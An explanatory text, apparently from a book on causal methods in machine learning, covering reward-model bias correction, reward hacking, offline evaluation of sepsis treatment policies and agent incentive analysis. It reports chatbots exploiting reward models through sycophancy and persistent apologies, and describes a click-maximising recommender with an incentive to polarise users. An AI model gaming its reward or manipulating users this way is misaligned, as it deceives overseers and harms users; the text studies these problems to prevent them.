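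One test of the method used a case with a known answer: whether a film review starts with a vowel should not affect its reward score. Typing errors were added to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 with its errors, −5.6 when rewritten to start with a consonant, and −5.6 when rewritten again to start with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and wrongly attributes a 2-point loss to the vowel. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the errors became more frequent, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

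On leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The paper shows these effects as bar charts, but it also prints the scores of eight randomly chosen answers, which are enough for a rough comparison. This calculation is not in the paper:

| Estimated effect of length on the score | Eight answers |
|---|---|
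| Naive comparison | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.019 |
| Double rewrite | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few to measure an effect, but the order of the numbers fits Reber and colleagues' suggestion that the well-known length bias of reward models may be largely an artefact of naive measurement. They also found that a model designed to correct this bias had improved less than it seemed, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

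The side effects cancel if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score independently of the attribute. The first condition fails if the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens a response and removes them whenever it shortens one. RATE's estimate for length will then include the effect of the bullet points. The second fails if a reward model deducts more for spelling mistakes in long answers, in which case an estimate from corrected text will not hold for uncorrected text.

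The estimate of length's effect will also be too small if the second rewrite does not make the answer as short as it originally was, because the two texts will then differ less in length than the originals did. Some attributes make no sense for some texts. For example, when told to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, the rewriter produced a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

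### Penalising a named attribute

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to remove an unwanted effect during training. In their causal graph, a suspect attribute Z, such as length, affects the answer, the answer determines its true reward, and the true reward affects the rater's choice. A separate arrow from Z to the choice represents the rater's bias. The reward model's score should stay the same if Z changes and everything Z does not affect stays fixed.

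Testing this directly would require edited versions of every answer, so they use a consequence of it. In their graph, a score with this property must be statistically independent of Z. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = −Σ log P(the rater's choice) + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′)

Pₘ is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

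One test concerned sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, which OpenAI's GPT-4o later displayed in public. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80 per cent of training pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20 per cent. They then trained chatbots on the resulting rewards and drew 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64 per cent with the basic penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional penalty.

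The apparent large improvement is hard to interpret because a chatbot that used the phrase in 49 of 50 responses to every prompt would score zero. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a score of 19.78 per cent would correspond to a chance of about 97 per cent, since 0.97 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.2. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't determine it from the published figure. The user's guess in these prompts was always correct, so the test shows reliance on a phrase, not a willingness to endorse mistakes.

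The researchers altered a set of Yelp reviews so that every positive one mentioned food. For reviews that mention price, the conditional penalty cut a measure of bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 71 to 99 per cent. It also reduced bias on IMDB film reviews that mention music, but accuracy fell from 74 to 56 per cent. On the same reviews, the basic penalty raised accuracy to 88 per cent but removed much less of the bias.

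The invented comparisons show how the penalty can go wrong. A perfect judge of accuracy would give longer answers higher scores on average, because 90 per cent of them are accurate, compared with 10 per cent of the shorter ones. The penalty would count this difference as bias. The graph of Wang and colleagues implies independence only if nothing else links length to quality, but in this example the writer's knowledge affects both.

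### Training on edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome, a method that does not require a list of suspected spurious attributes. Crome's causal graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, which may be numerous and unknown. Only the question and the causal attributes determine the true reward. A language model names the causal attributes and then edits answers to create two kinds of training pair.

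The first kind trains the reward model to respond to the qualities that matter. The editor improves an answer in one respect or worsens it, for example by inserting a factual error, and the better version is labelled as preferred.

These edits have side effects too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. The second kind of pair therefore matches two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two explanations of photosynthesis are equally unhelpful as answers to a question about train fares, so the longer one should not score higher. The training loss pushes the difference between their scores towards zero.

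Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B that evaluates two answers together. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.22 | 97.90 | 63.64 | 77.48 | 85.88 |
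| RRM | 82.54 | 97.12 | 71.05 | 74.70 | 87.27 |
| Crome | 87.84 | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 |

When the same network scored each answer separately, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.0 points, and Crome did 3.3 points worse than RRM on harder chat. Most of the gain comes from safety and reasoning, where it is easier to say what makes an answer right.

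Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench, which changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning. These results suggest that what a network learns from the photosynthesis pairs carries over, at least in part, to relevant answers. The pairs alone don't ensure this, because a network could satisfy them by learning to ignore length only when an answer is off the subject.

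The paper also proves, under idealised conditions, that the number of spurious attributes only weakly affects the error in the learned reward. One condition is that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The paper's own example, in which clarity affects length, violates this condition, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### When length is quality

All these methods require a decision about which features of a response should affect its reward. Extra length may improve a proof by making room for every step, but someone who asks for a train time wants one line. Wang and colleagues leave this decision to the engineer who specifies Z. In Crome, a language model makes it by listing the causal attributes, and any attribute missing from the list is treated as spurious.

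Causal methods can settle part of this. Researchers could pad some answers with repetition, add useful detail to others, and ask raters to compare each with the original. The comparisons would show whether length changes raters' choices, and which kind of length does, but not whether length should matter to them. If raters reward padding, the effect of length on their choices may be a bias or a taste, and the data would look the same either way. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues define what is "true" as what the user believes to be true.

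Simulations tend to avoid the problem by assuming which features affect preference. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates a causal reward model that correctly ignores length, but in a simulation designed so that length has no effect on preference. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five biases chosen in advance, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and concedes that it is unclear how well the method extends to others.

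The other features a reward model responds to can be hard to guess. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The chatbot trained on those scores apologised persistently, and its training collapsed.

### Remedies under prolonged optimisation

A reward model that does well on fixed comparisons may still fail once an agent trains on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to a change of distribution, since training moves the agent towards answers different from those the reward model learned from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that optimising hard enough against an imperfect reward model can lower the score from a better reward model. This happened both with reinforcement learning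 and with best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

Crome's published evidence on this point comes from best-of-n, in which a reward model picks the best of n answers from a chatbot. GPT-4 compared Crome's choices with those of an ordinary reward model. With n = 4, Crome won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 14 per cent, and with n = 32 it won 45 per cent and lost 22 per cent. The rest were ties. Crome thus won about twice as often as it lost in both cases. But the chatbot itself doesn't change in best-of-n, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original chatbot would almost never have written.

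*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that remedies aimed at a single bias redirect optimisation pressure. If so, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for padding its answers may turn to something else that the reward model overrates, and an engineer who measured only length would conclude that the remedy had worked.

A correction can also increase the bias it was meant to reduce, even if the chatbot isn't trained any further. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models whose developers had already trained them to avoid length bias. On unfamiliar data, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for one model and did not change significantly for others.

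*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains the network to separate causal from non-causal factors, and uses an adversary to remove information about the reward from the non-causal factors. It still tests that separation on two known sources of bias, length and sycophancy.

The apology case prompted a different approach, which uses the chatbot's internal activations to update the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that these activations differed clearly between eight responses that exploited the reward and eight normal ones. Such a signal could expose an exploit that nobody had thought to list, but sixteen responses are too few to show how often it would.

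## Learning treatment policies from hospital records

Hospitals would not let an untrained agent experiment on patients, but they have years of records showing which treatments doctors chose and which patients survived. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such records. The doctors' way of choosing treatments is called the behaviour policy, and off-policy evaluation uses the records to estimate how well a different policy would do.

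Hospital records leave out some of the reasons doctors choose treatments, which distorts estimates of what each treatment does. The same problem arises in driving, where a policy can go wrong when it imitates an expert who had information the policy lacks.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make a patient's organs fail. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Doctors don't know for certain how much of each a particular patient needs, and practice varies widely. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of both.

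*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The system splits each patient's stay into 4-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states. It then suggests a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor.

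The policy came from policy iteration, a standard algorithm that requires the probability of a patient moving from each state to every other state after each dose. The algorithm starts with any policy, calculates the expected outcome from each state, switches each state to the dose with the best expected outcome, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Counting what happened to recorded patients gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state among patients in state s who received dose a. A doctor choosing a dose instead needs P(s′ | s, do(a)), the probability of the next state if the doctor gives dose a to a patient in state s.

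The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarizes the main evidence for it, which is that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones had the best survival rates, and outcomes worsened as the gap grew. Digital Health's *Imperial College scientists create AI system to help treat sepsis* (2018) reported a claim that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98 per cent of the time. No doctor had yet treated a patient on the system's advice, so any such comparison was an estimate from records.

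### How a good treatment can look harmful

In this invented example, half the patients are severely ill and half mildly. Doctors treat 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. For 2,000 patients, the results are:

| | Treated | Of these, survive | Untreated | Of these, survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 765 (85%) |
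| All | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 805 (80.5%) |

Treatment helps both groups. But if the records leave out severity, only the bottom row remains, and treated patients appear to have a survival rate 17 percentage points lower. The adjustment formula gives the real effect. Survival would be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 77.5 per cent if everyone were treated and 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 62.5 per cent if nobody were, so treatment raises survival by 15 percentage points.

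An algorithm that learned from the bottom row would withhold treatment from everyone and predict that 80.5 per cent would survive. Survival would instead fall to 62.5 per cent, from 72 per cent under the doctors. Comparing patients by how closely their doctors had followed the policy would not reveal the mistake, because 80.5 per cent of the untreated patients, whose care matched the policy, survived, compared with 63.5 per cent of the treated patients.

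The AI Clinician may not have made the same mistake, because its 750 states are based on patients' recorded measurements, which carry a good deal of information about severity. The danger is in what doctors noticed beyond those measurements. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, gives the doctor's overall impression of a patient as an example. It concludes that reinforcement learning models for sepsis assume there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", and that most of their recommendations are hypotheses to test.

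Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. If doctors give less treatment to patients they think are dying, low doses will coincide with deaths, and a policy learned from the records may recommend higher doses for everyone. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) warn that earlier decisions shape the outcomes in records, and that models become biased towards more aggressive care when their datasets treat all sepsis as reversible. Komorowski was the lead developer of the AI Clinician and is now among those questioning the assumptions behind such systems.

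### States that contain the effects of treatment

Another common fault in this research is misaligning patients' conditions and treatments in time. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) reports that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found this fault in 80 per cent of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis. Tang's own earlier work also had it.

The usual method divides a patient's stay into equal windows and pairs a summary of the vital signs in each window with the treatment given in that window. Suppose a nurse starts a vasopressor at 1 p.m. in a window that runs from noon to 4 p.m. The summary then includes three hours of blood pressure readings raised by the drug. The algorithm treats this improved blood pressure as the condition that led the doctor to prescribe the drug, so the adjustment variable z in the adjustment formula contains an effect of the treatment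 x.

Tang and colleagues correct this by pairing the summary of each window with the treatment in the next one. In their simulations, policies with the fault recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged, while correcting it reduced mortality by 8 to 10 per cent. The fault can go unnoticed if the test data contain the same misalignment. Correcting it does not recover anything that doctors saw but did not record, and the reduction in mortality has so far been shown only in simulation.

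### Tests in hospitals

Before any test, the developers planned to run the AI Clinician in a hospital without showing doctors its advice. They would then check whether patients did better when doctors independently chose the treatment it recommended, according to IEEE Spectrum's report on the system. This avoids risk to patients, but the comparison has the same weakness as the one in the example, because doctors may agree with the system more often about patients who would have done well anyway.

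The first British study, AI Clinician XP1, showed off-duty intensive-care doctors batches of patient data along with the system's advice. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* protocol (2022) calls this a passive evaluation. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes the next step, which was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive-care units, with a target of 64 participants. The researchers planned to record technical failures, whether doctors thought each suggested dose was appropriate, and whether they would change their prescription in response. A large randomised trial was to follow.

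The XP2 study was due to finish in June 2023. Another copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. It is still unclear whether the AI Clinician's advice saves lives, because the randomised trial that could show this does not appear to have taken place.

Doctors' approval cannot replace such a trial. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, defined unsafe advice as doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. The study acknowledges the objection that nobody knows the correct doses in sepsis. A system that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend treatment that doctors would not have chosen, and they then have to judge whether the recommendation is an improvement or a mistake.

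Randomised trials can test the general direction of the advice without an algorithm. Morgenstern's *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) appraises a trial that compared restricted fluid and early vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports another trial, in which Ithan Peltan and colleagues compared two strategies for adding vasopressin, a second drug that raises blood pressure. They assigned the strategies by hospital and included 3,959 patients. One strategy recommended vasopressin once the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended it at 0.4. Within 28 days, 31.8 and 33.0 per cent of patients, respectively, had died, and the researchers concluded that the earlier start did not reduce mortality.

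These trials compare simple rules, so they don't show whether tailoring doses to each patient's condition would help. The vasopressin result also shows that differences between reasonable strategies can be small. A bias as large as the 32-point error in the example (from +15 to −17) would hide a difference of one or two points.

### When an agent learns from its own actions

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that agents generally escape hidden confounding when they learn by acting. If the agent knows everything that influenced its choice of action, it can hold all of it fixed, and nothing hidden is left to confound the two. In symbols, if the observations o include every direct cause of action a, then

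P(r | o, do(a)) = P(r | o, a)

This works when the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned rely on the same observations, a condition called observation-equivalence. An agent that learns online meets this condition because it produced the data itself. Learning from records can meet it too. For example, the first stage of training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, used games between human masters, and both the players and the program could see the whole board.

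The main example is a sports player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. The printed formula for scoring leaves out the player's health, but the description and the results include it. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time.

A coach who knows where players stand but not whether they are injured sees that half of all close shots score. If the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter of the shots will score, because half of those players will already be injured. The player, who knows about any injury, finds by both watching and intervening that a healthy player close to the goal scores half the time. Neither the coach nor the player knows the goalkeeper's health, but it does not confound the comparison because it does not influence the decision to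 shoot.

Schulte and Poupart also evaluate a policy of shooting half the time when close to the goal. A player who holds on to the ball has a 1/2 chance of being able to shoot later, which adds V/4 to the policy's value V. If each shot scores half the time, as in the records, V = 1/4 + V/4, so V = 1/3. With the true scoring rate of a quarter, V = 1/8 + V/4, so V = 1/6. Off-policy evaluation from the coach's records would therefore overestimate the policy's value by a factor of two.

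Their argument has an exception for questions asked in hindsight. An agent can answer "What would happen if I shot instead of passing?" using only ordinary probabilities from its experience. But "I passed and we failed to score, so what would have happened if I had shot?" is a counterfactual, and the failure is evidence about the conditions at the time. For example, it may make it more likely that the goalkeeper was healthy. Even an online agent needs a causal model to use that evidence.

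Bareinboim and colleagues make a wider case for causal models, arguing that online and off-policy learning together do not cover everything an agent might need to learn. They say an agent may also need to decide which variables to intervene on, act on information in its own intentions, or learn what it can from records and then improve its policy through experiments.

The two positions have little direct conflict. Schulte and Poupart show when an agent's own experience gives the right causal effects, and they agree that causal models offer the most when an agent learns from other people's decisions. An algorithm trained on hospital records learns from the decisions of doctors, who can examine the patient while the algorithm has only the record. Even a hospital willing to run trials would need to choose which of many possible policies to test.

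### Weighting the recorded patients

Importance weighting is a basic method of off-policy evaluation. It gives more weight to patients who received treatments that the new policy favours more than the doctors did. For a single decision, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where n is the number of patients, rᵢ is 1 if patient i survived, π is the new policy, and b(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that a doctor would choose the recorded treatment aᵢ for a patient in state sᵢ.

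Suppose the invented records include severity and the new policy is to treat everyone. Severe patients had a 0.9 chance of treatment, so each of their 540 treated survivors counts as 1/0.9 patients, which makes 600. Mild patients had a 0.1 chance, so each of their 95 treated survivors counts as 10 patients, which makes 950. Untreated patients have a weight of zero because the new policy leaves no one untreated. The estimated survival rate is (600 + 950) / 2,000 = 0.775, which is correct.

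If the records omit severity, every patient appears to have had a 0.5 chance of treatment. The same calculation then wrongly gives each of the 635 treated survivors a weight of 2, so the estimate is 1,270 / 2,000 = 0.635.

The method therefore requires that the recorded state leave no hidden confounder and that doctors have sometimes chosen each treatment the new policy might choose. The adjustment formula also requires both conditions.

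Sepsis care involves many decisions, and the weight of a patient's whole history is the product of the ratios for each decision. Suppose a policy recommends one dose in each of 12 blocks, and doctors give that dose half the time. The treatment would match the policy throughout for one patient in 2¹² = 4,096, or about four of the 17,083 in the AI Clinician's training data. Each of the four would have a weight of 4,096, so one more or one fewer death among them would greatly change the estimate.

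Researchers often use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, used it to compare doctors with a policy learned from records at 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Dividing by the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes and usually makes it steadier, but it adds some bias in small samples. The method still uses the same probabilities b, so it doesn't remove hidden confounding. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, proposed another method because they found that existing work on sepsis faced "a severe evaluation challenge".

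Another approach uses recorded proxies for the missing variable. For instance, a nurse's note that a patient looks grey gives some information about severity. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy-based algorithm, PACE, earned 65 per cent more reward under confounding, though they designed the test problems themselves. They also cite proofs that off-policy evaluation cannot generally give the right answer when confounders are hidden.

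### How much hidden confounding would change the answer?

If an exact answer is impossible, the records may still support a range of answers. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) assumes a limit on how much hidden information could have influenced treatment. This limit, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which the hidden information may change a patient's odds of receiving treatment, given what is in the record.

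With Γ = 1, the hidden information makes no difference to treatment. In the invented hospital, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 for a patient of unknown severity, 9 to 1 for a severe case and 1 to 9 for a mild one. The real Γ is therefore 9, though an analyst who has only the records would not know that.

Suppose the analyst tries Γ = 2 and wants to know how many patients would survive if everyone received treatment:

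1. Half the patients did receive it, and 63.5 per cent of them survived. The unknown quantity is q, the share of the other half who would have survived with treatment.
2. By Bayes' rule, limiting the odds of treatment to a factor of 2 also limits how much the two halves can differ. With treatment, deaths and survivals in the untreated half could each be at most twice as common as in the treated half, and at least half as common.
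3. Deaths were 36.5 per cent in the treated half, so they would be at least 18.25 per cent in the other half. This makes q at most 81.75 per cent.
4. Survivals were 63.5 per cent, so q is at least 31.75 per cent. The upper limit on deaths, 73 per cent, allows a lower q and therefore adds nothing.
5. Averaging the two halves gives overall survival between (63.5 + 31.75) / 2 = 47.6 per cent and (63.5 + 81.75) / 2 = 72.6 per cent.

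The same steps give a range for treating nobody:

| Γ | Survival if everyone receives treatment | Survival if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 80.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.4–69.6% | 75.6–83.8% |
| 2 | 47.6–72.6% | 70.8–85.4% |
| 9 | 35.3–79.7% | 44.7–89.2% |

With Γ = 1.5, treatment still looks harmful in the most favourable case. The ranges begin to overlap at Γ ≈ 1.87, and above that value the records no longer show which policy is better. At the true value of 9, the ranges contain the right answers, 77.5 and 62.5 per cent, but are too wide to guide treatment.

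The reliability of these bounds depends on the chosen Γ, which analysts cannot determine from the data. They can measure how much a recorded factor such as blood pressure changes the odds of treatment, then ask whether an unrecorded factor could change them as much. This gives doctors a specific claim to debate, although an unrecorded factor could always have a stronger effect than any recorded one.

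Kallus and Zhou use the bounds to choose a policy. They compare each candidate with a baseline, such as current practice, under the worst confounding that Γ allows, and pick the one that does best. If no candidate beats the baseline in that worst case, the method keeps the baseline. In the invented hospital, with a sufficiently large Γ, it would reject the policy of withdrawing treatment from everybody.

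The ranges grow quickly when there are many decisions. If hidden information could distort each of 12 weights by a factor of 1.2, their product could be off by a factor of 1.2¹², or about 9. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong et al., 2020) shows that even slight confounding at every step can badly bias the result. The paper obtains more useful bounds by assuming that hidden information directly affects only one decision. This assumption might suit a case where a doctor's first impression determines the initial treatment and later choices follow recorded measurements, but it would not suit one where doctors reassess the patient at the bedside every few hours.

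### Replaying a patient's history

A policy's average outcome can hide how it would have treated particular patients. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) replay individual patients' histories with different treatments so that doctors can look for implausible results. They demonstrate the method on a sepsis simulator.

A replay should keep whatever was special about the patient and change only the treatment. The model represents what was special as a random number for each possible outcome, gₖ = −ln(−ln Uₖ), where Uₖ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each gₖ therefore follows the Gumbel distribution. If outcome k has probability pₖ, the model adds gₖ to ln pₖ and picks the outcome with the highest total. This selects each outcome k with probability pₖ.

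Suppose an invented drug changes the probabilities of three outcomes. One draw of the random numbers gives:

| Outcome | g | Probability without the drug | Total | Probability with the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.10 | 0.5 | −0.59 |
| Stays in intensive care | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.89 | 0.4 | −1.12 |
| Dies | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.41 | 0.1 | −1.10 |

This patient dies without the drug but would have recovered with it. Nobody knows the random numbers for a real patient who died, so the program draws many sets consistent with the death and replays each one. Repeating this at every step of a patient's stay produces a set of alternative histories.

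Among the patients who died without the drug, the model implies that 39 per cent would have recovered with it, 11 per cent would have stayed in intensive care and 50 per cent would still have died. As in the example of the doctor's visit, a model that draws fresh random numbers for the second treatment would match any trial equally well, but it would predict 50, 40 and 10 per cent respectively. In other models that fit just as well, the share who would still have died ranges from 0 to 50 per cent.

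Oberst and Sontag choose the Gumbel-max model for a property they call counterfactual stability. A replay can change the observed outcome to another only if the new treatment multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. The drug multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.67, of staying in intensive care by 0.8 and of death by 0.5. A patient who recovered without the drug would therefore also recover with it, and one who stayed in intensive care might recover but would not die.

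The stability assumption is plausible for many treatments but wrong for some. A drug might save many patients while causing a fatal allergic reaction in a few who would otherwise have recovered. If the drug lowered the overall death rate, the model would rule out those deaths. No amount of data on outcomes under each treatment would correct this error, so support for stability has to come from medical knowledge of how the drug works.

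Hidden confounding is a separate problem, because the replay also needs the right probabilities for each treatment. If those come from records that omit severity, the alternative histories will be wrong in the same way as the averages. But the results can help doctors notice the error. If the model predicts that a patient who died would have survived with less treatment, a doctor can read the full notes and may find the reason for the higher dose.

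### When the first inclination carries information

Even a perfect randomised experiment can fail to use something that doctors know. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show this for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward each time. In their example, a casino exploits the hidden influences on gamblers' choices, so that the slot machine a gambler feels drawn to is the worse one to play.

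The hospital example needs one change to show the effect. Suppose treatment now harms mild cases, whose survival is 85 per cent with it and 95 per cent without. Severe cases and the doctors' habits stay the same. The doctor sees severity but the record does not include it. Someone does, however, write down whether the doctor was inclined to treat before a coin toss decides the treatment:

| Doctor's inclination | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
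|---|---|---|
| Treat | 62.5% | 45.5% |
| Do not treat | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| All patients | 72.5% | 67.5% |

An ordinary trial would produce only the bottom row, and an agent that learned from it would treat everyone, saving 72.5 per cent of patients. Following the doctor's inclination would save 76 per cent, because the inclination depends on severity, which the agent cannot see. An agent that could see severity could save 77.5 per cent.

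The rule is to choose the action a with the highest expected reward among cases with the same inclination i, written E[Yₐ | i], where Yₐ is the reward that action a would produce. Applying the rule means following the inclination in this hospital and going against it in the casino. An agent that averages over inclinations learns the correct value of E[Y | do(a)] but may choose worse actions than the rule would.

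Schulte and Poupart's argument relies on the agent knowing the causes of its own actions, but a doctor may be unable to say what made a patient look ill. Recording a program's inclination adds no information if the program computes it entirely from logged inputs.

With two treatments, researchers can sometimes fill in the table without asking doctors for their inclinations, if doctors normally act on them. In the existing records, doctors treated half of all patients, and 62.5 per cent of those treated survived. A trial on similar patients gives a survival rate of 72.5 per cent if everyone is treated. The survival rate q with treatment among patients whom doctors would have left untreated must then satisfy 72.5 = 0.5 × 62.5 + 0.5 × q, so q is 82.5 per cent. In the records, 89.5 per cent of those patients survived without treatment, so a hospital that treated everyone because treatment did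 better on average in the trial would harm them.

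## Analysing a recommender's incentives before training

The hospital studies began with decisions that doctors had already made. Before training an agent, a designer can ask what it would gain by influencing each part of its environment. The answer depends on the agent's objective and on which parts of the environment affect others, so a causal graph can provide part of it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its designers want it to match posts to each user's interests, without showing polarising posts that change the user's opinions and make the next click easier to get.

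### The recommender as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility it maximises. A decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, and the arrows into it come from whatever the agent can observe when it decides. The recommender's diagram has five nodes:

- The user's original opinions affect the recommender's model of those opinions, and also the opinions the user holds after reading.
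- The model of the user's opinions is what the recommender observes.
- The choice of posts is the decision. It affects the user's later opinions and the clicks.
- The user's later opinions, which *Agent Incentives* calls influenced opinions, also affect the clicks.
- The clicks are the utility.

An invented example adds numbers. At the start of a month 80 per cent of users are moderate and 20 per cent are partisan, and the recommender's model identifies them correctly. It shows each user either balanced or polemical posts. Balanced posts change nobody's opinions, but polemical posts turn half of the moderates into partisans. The average number of clicks per ten posts is:

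| Posts | User ends up moderate | User ends up partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 2 |
| Polemical | 3 | 8 |

Users who stay moderate click more on balanced posts. But polemical posts get an average of (3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5 clicks from users who start out moderate, because half of them become partisans. The policy that maximises clicks therefore shows polemical posts to everyone, and gets 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 6 clicks per user.

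### Four kinds of incentive

Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have, and give a graphical test for each. The tests for response incentives and value of control first remove the arrows from useless observations, which are those that add no information about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known.

| Property | Meaning | Test on the graph |
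|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could earn more by observing X before deciding | If the agent observed X, X would not be a useless observation |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy would change its decision after some change to X | A directed path leads from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could earn more if it could also set X | A directed path leads from X to the utility |
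| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects the utility by way of X | A directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility |

Value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. It differs from a response incentive, as Everitt and colleagues show with an example about university admissions. A program predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects grades, and gender affects neither. An accurate program will respond to race through the school, even though it never observes race and observing it would not improve the predictions. If the university hides the school from the program, the program can no longer respond to race, but knowing race would now help it predict grades.

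The last two properties differ for the user's original opinions. If the recommender could make every user a partisan from the start, it would get 8 clicks instead of 6, so those opinions have value of control. But no post can change what a user thought before reading it, so they have no instrumental control incentive. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an incentive should cover only variables that the agent can influence, because it should help predict what the agent does.

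The influenced opinions do have an instrumental control incentive, because they lie on the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. In symbols, the incentive exists if every optimal policy satisfies

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some alternative decision d and some observation o. U is the utility under the agent's actual decision. U(X_d) is the utility if the agent keeps that decision but X takes the value it would have had under d.

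For a moderate user, the optimal policy shows polemical posts and gets 5.5 expected clicks. If it showed the same posts but the user's opinions developed as they would have under balanced posts, it would get 3. The other 2.5 expected clicks come from changing the user's opinions. This difference is a path-specific effect, like the door's effect through the key in the maze experiments.

### What the path test can establish

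The path test is sound, which means that if the graph has no such path, no model with that graph has the incentive. Without the path, either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d is the same as X, or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d makes no difference. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

The test is also complete. For every graph with such a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive. In one simple example, each variable on the path just copies the variable before it. Therefore, no other test could rule out more incentives from the graph alone.

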